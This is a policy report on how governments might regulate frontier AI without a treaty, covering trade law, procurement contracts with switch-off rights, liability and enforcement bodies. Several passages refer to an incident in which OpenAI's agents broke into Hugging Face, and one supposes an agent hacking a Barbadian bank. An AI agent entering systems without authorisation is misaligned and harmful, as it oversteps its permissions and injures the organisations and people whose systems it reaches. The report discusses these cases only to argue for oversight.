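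LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, propose conditions of the second kind. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would open their combined markets only to developers that accepted independent audits and testing before deployment. They would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. A developer might abandon one small market to avoid an audit but could hardly abandon all of these at once. LaForge and Orr concede that so many governments would find it difficult to agree.

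Such conditions must comply with trade law. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a member may not treat one country's suppliers worse than another's. In sectors it has specifically committed to open, it also may not favour its own companies. The agreement allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or public order, but not for disguised protectionism. In the online gambling case that Antigua won against the United States, WTO judges accepted in 2005 that the United States could restrict remote betting to protect public morals, but the American defence failed because a statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. France would likewise weaken its case if it demanded audits from OpenAI but excused Mistral AI, whereas applying the same published test to both would give it a reasonable defence.

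### Retaliation and dependence

A sound legal defence would not stop the United States from retaliating. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that fell mainly on American companies. Canada abandoned the tax two days later, before anyone had ruled on whether it was lawful. A coalition would be harder to punish than Canada, but Washington could offer one member a better deal for leaving.

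A second weakness, shown by the suspension of Anthropic's models, is that a country has little leverage when it threatens to exclude a model its own hospitals and banks depend on, particularly when a foreign government can cut them off first. MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reports that the United States stopped foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 2 December Ursula von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*.

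European leaders want to reduce the dependence by building more at home. Eight large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, agreed that day to work together on AI and chip projects. But Macron admitted the next day that progress was very hard without Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). European alternatives may eventually strengthen the threat of exclusion. For now, a government would be wiser to demand modest measures, such as prompt incident reports, that a developer would accept to keep its customers.

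### A right to switch off

In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked that buyers be able to shut off an AI system in an emergency as "a condition of the sale", a narrower power than control over a whole market. When asked, she also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

The first demand fits well into a government's purchasing contracts. The main WTO rules on services do not apply to what a government buys for its own use, although a separate procurement agreement limits discrimination among its members. Barbados could require a supplier to:

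- cut off an agent's access to government systems on request
- report any incident that affects those systems within 24 hours
- keep the logs and give investigators access to them
- pay for damage and accept arbitration

Arbitration would help a small country collect damages abroad. More than 170 states, including Barbados and the United States, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. If Barbados won damages in arbitration, it could therefore ask a court in California to enforce the award. Barbados would have more trouble collecting a fine, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties.

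Switching off a system can also harm the buyer. A hospital that relied on a model to schedule operations would need a tested way to work without it, or nobody would dare to switch it off. The right to switch off a system would not stop an outside agent from attacking a Barbadian bank, because neither the bank nor the government would have bought that agent. The bank would have to sue the developer for its losses and persuade a court that it had jurisdiction and that the developer had been careless.

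### Why wait for a treaty?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments already have most of the law they need. When 20 countries issued the Call for Control in September, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments had lost control of companies, not of a technology. cash.ch reports his argument:

1. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies would carry on undisturbed in the meantime.
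2. The European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing EU law and existing laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable.
3. If executives faced prison, or their companies faced fines in the billions, the irresponsible conduct would soon stop.

Spielkamp is right about speed. The AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks after gaining its powers, and Italy's regulator used existing law to act against ChatGPT. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast, is still not in force two years after governments began signing it.

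The second step is weaker for hacking laws. The main US computer crime statute generally punishes people who intend to enter a system without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI's managers intended their agents to enter Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) therefore calls for a new corporate offence. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011, under which a company is guilty if someone pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would avoid the question of intent, but it would require new legislation.

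Enforcement also needs investigators. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue in Common Dreams' "Urgency Is Real" that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the Hugging Face break-in. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body like the one that investigates plane crashes, with power to compel documents and testimony. Ramzanali and Lenhart favour an expert agency that would also enforce safety testing, because they think repeatedly improvising with old laws makes later regulation harder.

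Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, calls Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence "somewhat surprising". Even if Narayan is right about copyright, a British ban on training would not make a model trained in California any safer for British users.

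### What national law cannot reach

Defenders of a treaty reply that a country's market rules do not bind a developer that never sells there, even though the developer's agents can still break into computers in that country.

National law also tends not to cover what companies do before they release a model. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that companies' testing procedures were dangerous before any outsider had access to the models, and they want legally supervised research protocols. The gap comes partly from how legislators have drafted their laws. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and it can do so because many of the laboratories are there. A country that only buys AI has to rely on a treaty or on the law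 of the place where the developers are based.

The third limit, the reach of national law, is the hardest to remove by better drafting. A court in one country usually cannot give orders to another country's government. California's attorney general can sue a laboratory in San Francisco but cannot enter one in Hangzhou. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, calls national action "indispensable" but adds that countries differ greatly in their ability to manage the risks. Tightening its own law gives a government no assurance that its rival will do the same.
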